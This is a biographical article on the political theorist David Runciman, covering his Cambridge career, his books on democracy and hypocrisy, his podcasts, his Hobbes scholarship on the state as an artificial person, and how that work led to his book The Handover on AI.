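# David Runciman: Cambridge political theorist, podcaster and commentator on AI

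## His career at Cambridge

David Runciman (born 1967) is a British political theorist who taught at the University of Cambridge until 2024. He also writes for the London Review of Books and hosts Past Present Future, a podcast on the history of ideas. People interested in AI read him mainly for *The Handover* (2023), in which he argues that states and corporations are artificial agents that people built centuries before AI, and that the effects of AI will depend on how it combines with them. On its page about him, the publisher Profile Books promotes the book by asking whether it matters if people cede power to AI, "especially if we have been there before".

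### Trinity and Trinity Hall

Runciman's record is hard to follow without knowing how Cambridge divides academic life between colleges and departments. A college is a self-governing institution with its own buildings, money and members. It admits undergraduates, houses them and arranges their supervisions, the small classes in which students discuss their work with a teacher. A department is part of the university and is responsible for one subject. It plans the courses, runs the lectures, examines the students and organises research.

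For most of his career, Runciman held a university post and a college fellowship at the same time, as many academics do. Colleges and departments hire separately. Trinity College, Cambridge's *College Lectureship and Fellowship in Modern History and Politics* (2025), for example, invited applications in November 2025 from people who would give "a significant number of supervisions" across three degree courses. The University of Cambridge advertised a professorship in politics, starting in September 2025, with duties that included lecturing, research, examining and administration.

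He went to school at Eton College, where he won the Newcastle Scholarship, and then studied at Trinity College. He almost certainly arrived there as an undergraduate in 1985, having turned eighteen that March. The historian Boyd Hilton wrote a Trinity memoir of Runciman's father, the sociologist Garry Runciman, titled *Walter Garrison Runciman, CBE, FBA, 3rd Viscount Runciman of Doxford (1934-2020)*. In it he puts "Trinity, 1985" after the son's name, and colleges usually identify former students by their year of entry.

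Runciman has an M.A. and a Ph.D., both apparently from Cambridge. The university's later notices name the awarding university for colleagues with degrees from Leeds or Plymouth, but they name no other university beside his degrees. The notices do not date his doctorate, but he must have finished the thesis by 1997, when Cambridge University Press published his adaptation of it, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State*, a study of the idea that a state can be a person.

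The public record is thinnest for the years between his arrival as a student and 2004. The Cambridge University Reporter (2004), the university's official journal, carried a notice on 4 February of his reappointment in Social and Political Sciences, from 1 January 2004 until the retiring age. He therefore had a permanent job at Cambridge from the age of 36. A reappointment implies an earlier appointment, probably for a fixed term, as several newcomers in the same notice had contracts of three or five years. The notice does not give the post's title or the date he first took it up.

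That notice gives the letter T beside his name, the university's code for Trinity College. Six weeks later, Trinity Hall, a separate college, had elected him to a staff fellowship in politics for three years from 1 October 2004, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Trinity Hall* (2004). A fellow is a senior member of a college, who normally teaches its students and has a say in running it. He evidently stayed well beyond the three years, because the university still listed him under Trinity Hall in 2012, 2014 and 2017.

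It is uncertain whether he had earlier held a research fellowship at Trinity College. The letter T marks college membership, which former students keep, and neither notice from 2004 mentions a Trinity fellowship.

### The history of political thought

Runciman's subject at Cambridge was the history of political thought. Historians in this field study what earlier writers meant by words still used in politics, such as "state", "liberty" and "representation", and what those writers hoped to achieve by arguing as they did. Cambridge is closely associated with an approach that Quentin Skinner and John Dunn set out in the late 1960s. They held that before judging a text, a reader has to find out whom the author was answering, which events lay behind the dispute, and how the first readers would have understood its words. Runciman has also worked in the neighbouring subject of political theory,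 in which scholars ask whether an argument about power is a good one, whoever first made it.

Runciman has returned most often to Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the English philosopher who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in exile in Paris while civil war was bringing down the English monarchy. Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in constant fear of one another, and that they can escape it by agreeing with one another to let one person or assembly act in everyone's name. This agreement creates the state, which Hobbes called Leviathan, after the sea monster in the Book of Job, and pictured as an artificial man made of many people.

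*Professor David Runciman*, his departmental profile at the University of Cambridge, lists ten publications, three of which have Hobbes or Leviathan in their titles. One is a 2010 chapter whose title raises the question of whether Hobbes's theory of representation was "anti-democratic or proto-democratic". The question is typical of the field. Hobbes openly preferred monarchy, but his theory explains how one body can act in the name of millions of people, as every elected government claims to do. A historian can therefore ask whether democrats later adopted reasoning that Hobbes had developed for another purpose.

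The same profile lists his other research interests as the history of democracy, theories of the state and of political representation, technology's role in democratic politics, and the political divides between generations and between levels of education. These interests are unusually broad for a historian of ideas, and many of them concern the present day.

### Reader, professor and head of department

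Runciman was next promoted to reader, which at Cambridge was the rank just below professor. British universities reserve the title "professor" for their most senior academics, whereas American universities use it for most of their permanent teachers. According to Cambridge University Library's history of the office, since 1926 the university has normally created each readership for a particular person, to give senior academics more time for research and less routine teaching.

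The University of Cambridge (2008) did not list him among its readers for the autumn term of 2008, but by December 2012 he had been promoted to Reader in Political Thought in the Department of Politics and International Studies (POLIS). During this period, or shortly before it, he considerably strengthened his case for promotion with two books published in 2008, *Political Hypocrisy* and, with Monica Brito Vieira, *Representation*, and then the chapter on Hobbes.

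He was a reader only briefly. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2012) announced his election as Professor of Politics from 1 January 2013, a chair the political scientist Andrew Gamble had held from 2007. Cambridge calls this an election because a board of electors chooses the professor. The boards for three other chairs, listed in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2017), each had a deputy of the vice-chancellor presiding and included both Cambridge professors and outsiders, from places as far apart as Ibadan, Stockholm and Macau. A similar board presumably chose Runciman, so his appointment reflected a judgement from beyond his own department.

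On 24 February 2015, just over two years after taking the chair, Runciman gave his inaugural lecture, the public talk in which new professors customarily introduce themselves and their subject to the university. Its title was "Political Theory and Real Politics in the Age of the Internet". With his background he could have chosen Hobbes or the history of democracy, so his choice of the internet shows how much technology already figured in his academic work, eight years before he published a book about AI.

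By then he was also running POLIS. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2014) lists his appointment as head of department from 1 October 2014 to 30 September 2017, and in July 2017 the university extended it by one year, for a total of four. Senior academics head a department for a fixed term before returning to ordinary duties, and the post carries no higher rank than professor. The head is responsible for the budget and staff, allocates teaching and administrative work, takes part in hiring decisions, and represents the department within the university.

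During his headship, Runciman also directed two research projects, one on conspiracy theories and democracy and one on technology and democracy, according to *David Runciman*, a page from CRASSH, Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities. His first podcast, Talking Politics, also dates from these years.

### Honours and a new research centre

The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national body for the humanities and social sciences, elected Runciman a Fellow in July 2018, a little over two months before his headship ended. Its announcement listed technology's relationship with politics among his research areas, along with democratic ideas, political theory and the history of political thought (British Academy, 2018).

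The Academy had voted to enlarge its fellowship, and in the year he joined it took in 76 people, the largest group in its 116-year history. That probably made election a little easier, though only 52 of the places went to scholars at British universities, across every subject from archaeology to economics. Mary-Kay Wilmers, then the editor of the London Review of Books, became an honorary fellow in the same round.

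The Royal Society of Literature, a charity that represents writers, made Runciman a Fellow in 2021, an honour for writing rather than scholarship. The Voice (2021) reported that candidates needed two published works of outstanding literary merit and the backing of an existing Fellow or Honorary Fellow, and that the society chose 29 new Fellows that summer. His literary agency, RCW, says in *David Runciman* that he had already been shortlisted for the David Watt prize for political journalism in 2007, before he became a reader.

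Between these two elections, in 2020, he started the Centre for the Future of Democracy within Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, another Cambridge centre whose advisory board he once sat on, calls him the founding director of the Centre for the Future of Democracy on its page *David Runciman*. According to an older University of Cambridge staff page, his own work there dealt with democracy for children and young people. This work grew out of his interest in generational divides, which the department lists among his research fields, and had no particular connection with AI.

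### Leaving the university

Runciman was on sabbatical and research leave for all three terms of the 2023–24 academic year, according to the older staff page. His last regular teaching for POLIS was therefore probably in the first half of 2023, the year *The Handover* came out.

In April 2024, before his year of leave had ended, Runciman decided to resign his post and work on Past Present Future full time. He was 57, and twenty years earlier the university had given him a job until retirement. Academics who broadcast usually keep their university salary, as Runciman had done since 2016, but he was now giving his up for a podcast that was about a year old.

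Cambridge afterwards made him Honorary Professor of Politics, a title that formally ties a scholar to a department without a place on its permanent staff. The department's profile lists the title but gives no date for it. The university appointed Duncan Kelly, its Professor of Political Thought and Intellectual History since 2018, to Runciman's former chair as Professor of Politics from 1 July 2025.

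## His books, essays and podcasts on democracy

Runciman wrote most of his books about democracy while he held his Cambridge post, but he aimed them at readers outside the university. Several began as Oxford lectures, essays for the London Review of Books or podcast episodes. He returns most often to why democracy has lasted so well despite looking so unimpressive from day to day, and what might end it.

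### Political Hypocrisy

*The Politics of Good Intentions* (2006) collects Runciman's essays from around the time of the invasion of Iraq. In it he asks what was new about politics after the attacks of 11 September 2001, focusing mostly on Tony Blair, then the British prime minister. *Politics as Theatre*, a hostile survey of Runciman's books by the sociologist Dylan Riley, describes Runciman's account of how Blair talked about risk. In that account, Blair could argue that the danger from terrorism was too well known to ignore, or that nobody could ever fully know it, whichever suited the occasion. He also freely admitted how bad he might look, which made it hard to call him a hypocrite.

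Runciman took up that last point in the Carlyle Lectures at Oxford in 2007, which became *Political Hypocrisy* (2008). Waldron explains in *What to Tell the Axe-Man* that politicians have to talk about complex issues as though they were simple and hide some of the deals that get things done. So if hypocrisy is still a vice in politics, it must mean more than saying one thing and doing another.

The word "hypocrisy" comes from the Greek for playing a part on stage, and Runciman thinks democratic politicians cannot avoid playing one. Voters want leaders who resemble them, but those leaders also have power over them, so politicians have to act like ordinary people even though their job sets them apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An 'inevitable' part of democratic life* (2008) quotes his conclusion that liberal democracy is "only sustainable if mixed with a certain amount of dissimulation and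 pretence".

He was partly answering Judith Shklar, a political theorist who had ranked cruelty as the worst vice and wanted liberals to worry less about hypocrisy. Runciman thought few people could follow this advice, because nobody likes being fooled and hypocrisy is so easy to find that politicians will always be tempted to expose it in their rivals. He tried instead to separate harmful kinds of hypocrisy from those people should tolerate.

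His best guide was Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born doctor in London whose *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) caused a scandal in 1723. Mandeville argued that a trading nation grows rich on greed and pride. Real virtue would mean conquering these passions, and trade would suffer if many people did so. Pretended virtue doesn't harm trade in this way, because a merchant who pretends to be generous to win respect still works for profit. He learns to keep up the act because he fears scorn.

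Runciman calls it first-order hypocrisy when someone knowingly hides a vice behind a show of virtue. In second-order hypocrisy, the person comes to believe the show. According to Philobiblon's *Reading Political Hypocrisy by David Runciman*, a reader's notes on the book, Mandeville thought the second kind far more dangerous because such people succumb to what they were trying to manage.

Runciman applied the distinction to American politicians. Hillary Clinton, who was running for president when the book came out, had an obviously artificial public manner, and he thought she was unlikely to forget that it was artificial. He thought Bill Clinton was more likely to deceive himself because he had limitless faith in his own good heart.

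David Willetts, then a Conservative member of parliament, drew the opposite lesson from British politics in Prospect's *To thine own self be true* (2008). He thought that Gordon Brown, Blair's successor, was choosing policies to tell a story about his opponents, and that such knowing hypocrites were the worst. His example is a good one, because self-knowledge does not stop a politician from choosing bad policies, and voters cannot easily see who is deceiving himself. Times Higher Education's *Political Hypocrisy* (2008) also noted that some readers would want a more systematic account of when departures from the truth are acceptable. Runciman's book is more convincing on the narrower point that leaders who are sure of their own sincerity are hard to correct.

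### The Confidence Trap

Runciman started *The Confidence Trap* (2013) because he held two contradictory beliefs. He was sure democracy would survive whatever came next, because it had survived every crisis of the past century, but he was also sure it would not, because it was petty and short-sighted. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York (transcribed as Runciman and Myers, *The Confidence Trap*), he described how he worked through this contradiction.

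Halfway through his research, Runciman went back to Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and wrote *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville decided that democracy is better than it looks, whereas critics since Plato had held that it is worse. People see its quarrels and blunders every day, but it takes years to see its main strength, which is that it does not get stuck with its mistakes.

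In Runciman's account of the trap, people who live in a democracy tend to become impatient, because the benefits never seem to come when they want them, or complacent, because things have always worked out before. A crisis should cure both attitudes by showing what is at stake, but in practice it brings panic and confusion, politicians improvise, and the country muddles through. Most people conclude that democracy can survive a crisis, and few study what caused it. They then put off problems such as debt, confident that they will adapt when they have to.

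*Flirting with Disaster* (Plattner, 2014) quotes Runciman comparing this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve. Such games, he writes, "are harmless, until they go wrong". Each escape makes the next delay more tempting. In the Prospect interview *Crisis?*, he called this a moral hazard, the economists' term for the carelessness of people who think they are insured.

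The book covers seven crisis years: 1918, 1933, 1947, 1962, 1974, 1989 and 2008. In the first half of 1918, many people in the Allied countries thought they were losing the First World War because they were democracies. Woodrow Wilson, the American president, looked like a typical crowd-pleasing politician compared with Erich Ludendorff, the general who dominated Germany's war effort and seemed able to do whatever he wanted. The panic lasted into the summer, when people expected Paris to fall.

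Then the Allies began to win. Runciman argues that this was because their governments, despite making more mistakes than Germany's, had been able to drop them. They had also borrowed autocratic methods for the emergency and could give them up afterwards, while Germany's rulers could not experiment with democracy in the same way.

Wilson hoped to use the victory to build a lasting peace around a League of Nations, but he could not win enough support at home. The Allies' readiness to move on had rescued them from their errors, but it also kept them from holding on to their success. The next year in the book is 1933, when the leading democracies were four years into the Great Depression and a conference in London to stabilise the world economy broke up without agreement.

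Runciman admitted in his talk that this account of 1918 was "stylized, slightly cartoonish". Riley is much harsher in the later part of his review, which a blog reposted as *runciman review* (2020). He points out that more people could vote in Germany than in Britain until the end of the war, and that the Allies had far greater resources. The second point matters more, because if the Allies won because they had more resources, 1918 is poor evidence that democracies adapt better.

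Runciman took hope from the seven crises because democracies kept stumbling into trouble about every fifteen years and stumbling out again. He worried that confidence builds up with each escape, while new dangers may not leave time for a late recovery. His main example is climate change, whose effects come so long after their causes that voters may recognise them fifteen years too late. In 2013 he leaned slightly towards pessimism. By Riley's account, he was gloomier still in his afterword to the 2015 paperback, where he suggested that the crash of 2008 had been too small to make democracies change their ways.

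### Who is complacent?

The most serious objection to *The Confidence Trap* is that Runciman treats democracy as if it were a person who takes chances, gets things wrong and holds their breath. The historian Jackson Lears, in his article "Mistakes Get Made" in *The Nation*, kept wanting to ask who had power and who benefited. He thought treating democracy as a person did the most damage in the chapter on 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

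Runciman argues that public opinion made President Kennedy harder to outmanoeuvre in that crisis, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could see that American voters would not let Kennedy back down. Lears replies that a few men made the decisions in secret and could only guess what the majority wanted. Kennedy had also helped to cause the crisis by backing a failed invasion of Cuba and stationing missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. At the time, the United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Lears concludes that Kennedy himself brought the world close to nuclear war, and that blaming or crediting democracy hides his responsibility.

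Rita Hauser, an audience member at the Carnegie Council, raised a milder version of the objection, saying she found it hard to deal with "democracy writ large". Runciman answered that he was writing only about countries that had passed what he calls the confidence threshold, beyond which people take democracy for granted as the way to do politics. This clarifies which countries he means, but not who in them becomes complacent or makes the mistakes. It also weakens his evidence a little, because if a country where democracy collapsed, such as Germany in 1933, had by definition not passed the threshold, the survival of the others is less of a discovery.

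His answer is better when he writes about particular people. In the Prospect interview he discussed Alan Greenspan, who became head of the American central bank in 1987, shortly before a stock market crash as large as that of 1929. Share prices recovered within months, and two years later the Berlin Wall came down. Runciman thinks these events gave Greenspan faith that the system would right itself, which made him less alert to the dangers that led to the 2008 financial crisis. This explains the trap through one official's experience and beliefs, without treating democracy as if it had a mind. The theory is a good account of what people in charge come to believe, but it explains the Cuban missile crisis much less well.

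Runciman warns against complacency in *The Confidence Trap*, but Daniel Cohen, reviewing the book in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, found it hard to read so many stories of survival without feeling more confident about democracy.

### How Democracy Ends

In a London Review of Books essay in December 2016, after Donald Trump's election, Runciman argued that many Trump voters wanted to shake up the system but also trusted it to protect them from the man they had chosen. This argument applies the confidence trap to individual voters. He adapted the essay's title, "Is this how democracy ends?", for his next book on the subject, *How Democracy Ends*.

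In *How Democracy Ends* (2018), he argues that people who fear a return to the 1930s are looking for the wrong signs. According to the summary by his American publisher, Hachette Book Group, his reason is that Western societies are now "too affluent, too elderly, and too networked" to collapse as they did then. People with homes and pensions have a lot to lose from an uprising. Young men, who filled the private armies of the 1930s, make up a smaller share of the population. And plotters can no longer control the news by seizing a radio station.

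He contrasts two moments in Greek history. In 1967, army officers took power in Athens with tanks, and everyone could see that democracy was over. In 2015, Greek voters rejected the terms of an international bailout, and within days their government accepted harsh terms anyway. Parliament and the courts carried on, so people could argue about whether democracy had failed. Runciman expects the second kind of trouble, where elections continue but decide less and less, and voters become something like an audience.

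Runciman says democracy is having a midlife crisis. The Cato Institute's unfriendly review, *How Democracy Ends*, quotes his comparison of American democracy to a miserable middle-aged man, with Trump as his motorbike. In a midlife crisis, foolish behaviour and neglect of slower problems are a greater danger than sudden death. According to The Nation's *Democracy's Midlife Crisis*, Runciman fears that people fixated on fascism will miss climate change above all, but also the subtler damage done by social media.

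Runciman (2018) has chapters on coups, catastrophe, technological takeover and possible replacements for democracy. The introduction is headed 20 January 2017, the day Trump first took office, and the epilogue is headed 20 January 2053, another inauguration day. Evidently Runciman could picture Americans still swearing in presidents 36 years later, whatever else had changed.

The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 counts partly against Runciman's argument, since a violent crowd tried to stop a transfer of power. But the attempt failed, and Congress had confirmed the election result by the next morning, so the 1930s were not a much better guide. A harder complaint to answer comes from a critic of *How Democracy Ends*, excerpted on Book Marks, who says Runciman predicts democracy's slow death from old age but declines to speculate about how to avoid it.

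### Essays for the London Review of Books

Runciman has written for the London Review of Books since 1996. By June 2026, its page on him listed 104 pieces in the magazine and another 28 on its blog. Many are about politicians, including reviews of all three volumes of Charles Moore's biography of Margaret Thatcher, but he has also written about gambling and the cyclist Lance Armstrong. He drew on these essays for *Where Power Stops* (2019), a book of portraits of presidents and prime ministers. In it, he argues that high office reveals a leader's character more than it changes it.

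The magazine gives reviewers room to develop their own arguments, and Runciman typically uses the book under review to work out a puzzle about power. In January 2026 he reviewed *107 Days*, Kamala Harris's memoir of her 2024 campaign against Trump. He begins with a familiar theme of reporting on Trump's first term, that things were even worse behind the scenes than they looked. Harris had the opposite problem, because Trump could seem capable of empathy in private. Politicians normally gain by showing that a rival is nastier in private than in public, and Runciman asks whether Harris was supposed to warn voters that Trump was not as bad as he looked. Runciman had written about the masks politicians wear eighteen years earlier, in *Political Hypocrisy*.

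Runciman's essay of June 2026 begins with the word puzzles he does most mornings. It reviews *The Score*, a book by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen about games and scoring systems. Runciman argues that the arbitrary rules that make a game liberating to play can also make it oppressive. He extends this to society, where people need scoring systems to curb arbitrary power, but the same systems can encourage it. As in *The Confidence Trap*, he finds the benefit and the harm in the same feature. Riley finds this way of thinking evasive, and it can be, but here it reveals a real problem for anyone who wants to replace officials' discretion with fixed measures.

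### Talking Politics and Past Present Future

From 2016 to March 2022, Runciman hosted Talking Politics with Helen Thompson, a Cambridge professor of political economy. Each week they discussed current events with academics and other guests. The programme ran for more than 300 episodes and had 26 million downloads, or roughly 80,000 an episode.

During the first Covid lockdown in 2020, he added a series of solo talks called History of Ideas, each about one thinker and usually one text. The first series became *Confronting Leviathan* (2021), which follows arguments about the modern state and its power to protect or harm people, from Hobbes to Francis Fukuyama. A second series became *The History of Ideas* (2024), on writers from Rousseau to Shklar who asked whether societies had to be as unequal or unjust as they were.

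Past Present Future, which he launched on 27 April 2023, took its approach from these talks and is less tied to the week's news. New episodes come out on Wednesdays and Sundays. He speaks alone in some and interviews historians, novelists or scientists in others. Its listing, Runciman's *Past Present Future* (2023), showed 308 episodes in 2026, a few of them about AI.

He usually groups the episodes into series. One series on great political fictions treats novels and plays as sources of political ideas, much as he did with Anthony Trollope's novels in *Political Hypocrisy*. Series from 2025 include one on the history of revolutionary ideas and another, Politics on Trial, that retells famous court cases, beginning with the trial of Socrates in democratic Athens.

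## How his work on the state led him to AI

Runciman's doctoral thesis, which he published as *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), is about what people mean when they say that Britain declared war or that Greece owes money. A country has no body or mind, so it is unclear who acts when a state goes to war or borrows. It could be the ministers who make the decision, the citizens in whose name they make it, or the state itself.

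Anyone who answers "the state itself" has to explain how something without a body or a mind can act. One old explanation is that the state is an artificial person, a non-human thing to which people attribute actions, rights and duties. Lawyers treat companies this way. A company can own a factory, sign a contract and lose a court case, and it remains the same company after all its shareholders have changed.

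### A debt that outlives everyone

In 1917 the British government borrowed from the public to pay for the First World War. It cut the interest rate in 1932 and paid off the last of the loan in 2015. The debt belonged to the state, which still owed it after every minister who had agreed to it had died, along with nearly everyone who had lent the money or paid taxes at the time.

The debt cannot have been the ministers' own, because their heirs were never asked to pay it, and the citizens of 1917 could hardly have owed anything in 2015. The political theorist Sean Fleming makes a similar argument about treaties in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*. He argues that if treaties bound only a government or the citizens of the day, they would lapse whenever either was replaced.

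Hobbes based his answer on the idea that people can own actions as well as things. Runciman explains in his chapter *Hobbes and the person of the commonwealth* (1997) that Hobbes thought people could own only actions before there was a state. Someone who authorises an agent to buy a house owns the act of buying it, even though the agent signs the papers. In the agreement that creates a state, everyone authorises the same king or assembly. Hobbes called this representative the sovereign, and the state is the person whose part the sovereign plays.

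On this account, ministers signed for the loan in 1917 but the state borrowed the money. Later ministers took over the same part, as a new actor takes over Hamlet, and the debt came with it. Hobbes could hold this view without supposing that the state had a mind, though he had to accept that it could do nothing without a representative.

Otto von Gierke (1841–1921), a German jurist and historian, thought groups were more real than that. In his view, guilds, towns and states have lives and wills of their own, which the law recognises but does not create. The British state would then have owed the money just as a person owes a debt, and the deaths of its members would have made no difference. But it is hard to say what a group's will is, apart from what its members decide.

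F. W. Maitland (1850–1906), a Cambridge legal historian who translated part of Gierke's work, approached the problem through English law. In *The Crown as Corporation*, Maitland (1901) recalled a time when the king's peace died with the king and people then robbed one another. Lawyers later called the Crown a "corporation sole", a legal person consisting of one office-holder at a time, which Maitland thought a curious freak. English law also had the trust, in which trustees hold property for other people's benefit and are replaced when they die. Kim (2013) argues that public debt depends on the trust, because replaceable trustees can keep up obligations that would otherwise end when individuals die.

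Maitland never quite settled whether groups were real persons. He suggested that a fiction lawyers cannot manage without may be "very like the simple truth".

Maitland's successors, the English pluralists, went further. They included his pupil J. N. Figgis and the socialists G. D. H. Cole and Harold Laski. They argued that if the state is a person because it is a lasting group, churches and trade unions have as good a claim to be persons. They concluded that the state was one group among many and so could not be sovereign over the rest. They also had practical reasons to care about how the law treated groups. In 1904 the House of Lords gave the property of the Free Church of Scotland to a small minority who had refused to join a merger, on the grounds that the majority had departed from the church's founding doctrines. Figgis thought the judges had failed to see that a church is a living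 body that can change its doctrines.

Pluralism dominated English political theory in the 1910s and then collapsed. Runciman's chapter *The return of the state* (1997) dates the end to 1920, by which time Maitland and Figgis were dead and Laski had lost interest in group personality. In *The mask of personality* (1997), another chapter of the same book, Runciman argues that the pluralists took Hobbes for one more defender of state power and overlooked his theory of how groups become persons. He therefore returned to Hobbes in the last part of the book to ask what kind of thing the modern state is. This matters for his later work because Hobbes, unlike Gierke, saw the state as something people had built.

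### The argument with Skinner

Quentin Skinner, whose method had shaped the study of political thought at Cambridge, took up the same question in a lecture in May 1998. In *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State* (1999), he acknowledged a debt to Runciman's book but rejected its conclusion that Hobbes's state was a fictional person.

The disagreement starts with the word "he" in Hobbes's statement that when someone's words and actions represent another's, "then is he a Feigned or Artificiall person". "He" could be the representative or the person represented. Runciman had taken it to be the representative, as Hobbes seems to do shortly afterwards. On that reading the sovereign is the artificial person. The state is neither an artificial person, because it represents nobody, nor a natural one, so Runciman concluded that it must be a person "by fiction".

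Skinner thought this was the wrong way round, since a king is obviously a natural person and a state is not. He relied on Hobbes's later Latin works, where the artificial person is clearly the one represented. A client can appoint a lawyer, but a bridge, a hospital or a state cannot appoint anybody, so someone with authority over it must. Skinner called these "purely artificial" persons. The owner of a bridge authorises its overseer, and the people authorise the sovereign who acts for the state they have created.

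Skinner used the word "fiction" only for the theatre. When an actor playing Agamemnon gives an order, the audience only pretends that Agamemnon has given it, but Skinner argued that when a sovereign makes a law, the state truly has made it. Hobbes needed this to be true because he wanted to show that subjects who complain about the state's actions are complaining about something they authorised.

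Runciman replied in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000), drawing the line between "truly" and "by fiction" differently. He argued that actions truly belong to those who can authorise a representative and answer for what is done. A state cannot do this any more than a bridge can, so its actions belong to it by fiction. Hobbes's English text supports Runciman's reading, because it introduces the bridge as an example of something "represented by Fiction", a phrase Skinner had to call misleading.

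Runciman also argued that a fiction can be part of the real world. *Poznámka 51*, a footnote in the Czech journal Reflexe, quotes his description of the state as "a person by fiction, but also a person in the real world". Similarly, a banknote is only paper that people have agreed to treat as valuable, but someone without money can go hungry.

According to Brito Vieira, in *Making Up and Making Real*, Skinner changed his mind and adopted Runciman's view in his 2018 book *From Humanism to Hobbes*. She had written a book with Runciman and agrees with him, but she also names several scholars who doubt that Hobbes's state is a person by fiction, or a person at all.

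Fleming accepts Runciman's conclusion but not his reasoning. If every person is a representative, then a state, which represents nobody, should not count as a person. In *Reply to Critics*, Fleming resolves this problem by showing that Hobbes used "person" both for representatives and for those they represent. In *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash*, the political theorist Silviya Lechner nonetheless finds that Fleming's own reading draws heavily on Runciman.

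Another difficulty for both Runciman and Skinner is that Hobbes says things such as bridges cannot have representatives until there is a government. If the state is the same kind of person as a bridge, it would have to exist before anyone could create it. Their reading holds only if the state is a special case, which Hobbes never says.

### From states to companies

In the same year as his reply to Skinner, Runciman published *Is the State a Corporation?* (Runciman, 2000). He uses "corporation" in an older and broader sense than a business, to mean a body with an identity separate from that of its members. A state and a company can both be corporations in this sense, so a theory of one may help to explain the other.

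Runciman returns to Maitland's ideas and tries them out on the welfare state. A corporation owns its money, whereas a trustee looks after money that belongs to somebody else. Someone who has paid contributions for forty years has good reason to ask whether the government has been acting as an owner or a trustee.

Runciman and the historian Magnus Ryan then edited five of Maitland's essays as *State, Trust and Corporation* (2003). A review of the edition, *Maitland, F. W., State, Trust and Corporation*, describes Maitland's subject as the origin and development of corporations, among which he included families and guilds. By then Runciman had spent years studying the features that states share with companies, but his studies were in law and political thought, and he had not yet connected them with computers.

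### Technology and democracy

Technology became a regular part of his research about a decade later, through his work on democracy. He ran the Technology and Democracy project at CRASSH from 2014 to 2017, apparently with someone else, since the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy calls him the project's co-director.

He gave his inaugural lecture on politics and the internet while that project was running. The phrase "real politics" in the lecture's title recalls *Philosophy and Real Politics* (2008) by Raymond Geuss, a Cambridge philosopher. Geuss wanted political theorists to start with who holds power and what they do with it, rather than with an ideal of justice. Runciman was presumably asking what that advice meant once so much power was exercised through the internet.

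Runciman probably led Politics and Democracy, a project that mentioned AI by name, at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre for AI research. The post ran from 2016 to March 2020. Judging by the subject and the dates, half of the project's questions could have come from his earlier work.

The other half concerned whether democracies could manage AI. The transition to AI may take much longer than the few years between elections, and public opinion limits what governments can do. The researchers asked whether experts should therefore regulate AI with less democratic control, and how much that would reduce public confidence.

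The researchers also asked whether a machine could answer politically for its decisions, as an elected official is supposed to, and who would be accountable if it could not. Another question was whether a machine could represent someone or have a representative of its own, which Hobbes had asked about bridges. They then asked whether other kinds of artificial agency, such as corporate decision-making, could be models for understanding AI. An artificial agent is a made thing that can act in the world, whether or not it can think. Runciman later built *The Handover* on this comparison between AI and other artificial agents.

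In *How Democracy Ends* (2018), his chapter on technological takeover is more about the power of the companies that run digital networks than about intelligent machines. He argued there that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was a bigger threat to American democracy than Donald Trump, even though Zuckerberg meant it no harm. Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Facebook.

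By 2020 Runciman had linked states, companies and AI in a single argument, which he set out on Exponential View, a podcast hosted by the technology writer Azeem Azhar. According to the episode's description, corporations and states are artificial decision-making machines that have existed for hundreds of years and have greatly sped up the development of human societies. Runciman and Azhar discussed how this history could help people deal with the problems AI raises. The episode came three years before *The Handover* and more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

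### Rereading Leviathan

Runciman briefly explained how he connected the state with AI in a November 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis. He said he had read *Leviathan* many times before it struck him that Hobbes, in the opening, was describing the state as an automaton, or in modern language a robot (Lewis and Runciman, *Lewis-Runciman transcript*). He did not say when this happened.

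"Robot" is a slightly loose description of Hobbes's state, but Runciman is right that Hobbes puts the state among the machines. Hobbes begins by saying that human beings can make an artificial animal. He asks why automata, such as watches, should not count as having artificial life, and then calls the state an artificial man. Runciman told Lewis that Hobbes would have wanted such a state because Europe had just been through the Thirty Years War, which Runciman blamed on religious passion, and a state without beliefs or feelings promised to be safer than people.

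Runciman had known about Hobbes's machine imagery since at least 1997, though he remembered it as something he had never really focused on before. A footnote in Skinner's 1999 article, on whether Hobbes's state is more like a man or a machine, cites nine pages of Runciman's first book, published in 1997. The imagery probably came to matter more to him later, most likely because of his years of research on technology, though he did not give Lewis that reason.

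The automaton also adds self-movement, which his earlier work on persons lacked. Fleming points out that Hobbes's state has no more agency than a bridge, because somebody always has to act for it. That is enough to explain who owed the money in 1917. But a comparison with AI needs states and companies to move by themselves in a similar sense, by producing decisions that no individual in them quite made. The example Runciman gave Lewis was an ordinary meeting, after which people who were in the room throughout wonder how the decision came about.

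## The Handover and his views on AI

In *The Handover* (2023), Runciman takes the puzzle of a meeting whose outcome nobody quite chose and applies it to states, companies and AI. He opens by describing superhuman machines that people built to make their lives safer and richer, but that could also destroy them. Although this sounds like AI, he says people have been building such machines for centuries, including states such as the United Kingdom and India and companies such as BP and Amazon.

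### The argument

Runciman first separates thinking from acting, and argues that something can have great power in the world without being intelligent. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing, and groups of people can also get things done without thinking together. He describes a management training exercise in which a team must cross a carpet as if it were a dangerous river, using pieces of paper as islands. The team needs a shared plan and a way of helping everyone across, so it has to work as both a mind and a body. Other groups need only one of these. The slaves who built Egypt's pyramids served only as a collective body, since nobody asked for their views. Mathematicians who share a problem need only a collective mind.

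Runciman then compares Hobbes's state to an algorithm, a set of steps that turns inputs into results. He says it isn't literally a robot, because nobody can see or touch it. The historian George Dyson had gone further in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), comparing Hobbes's state to a brain spread across many people. Runciman rejects this because Hobbes never said the state had an intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought people were usually stupider in crowds and parliaments than alone, and he wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge.

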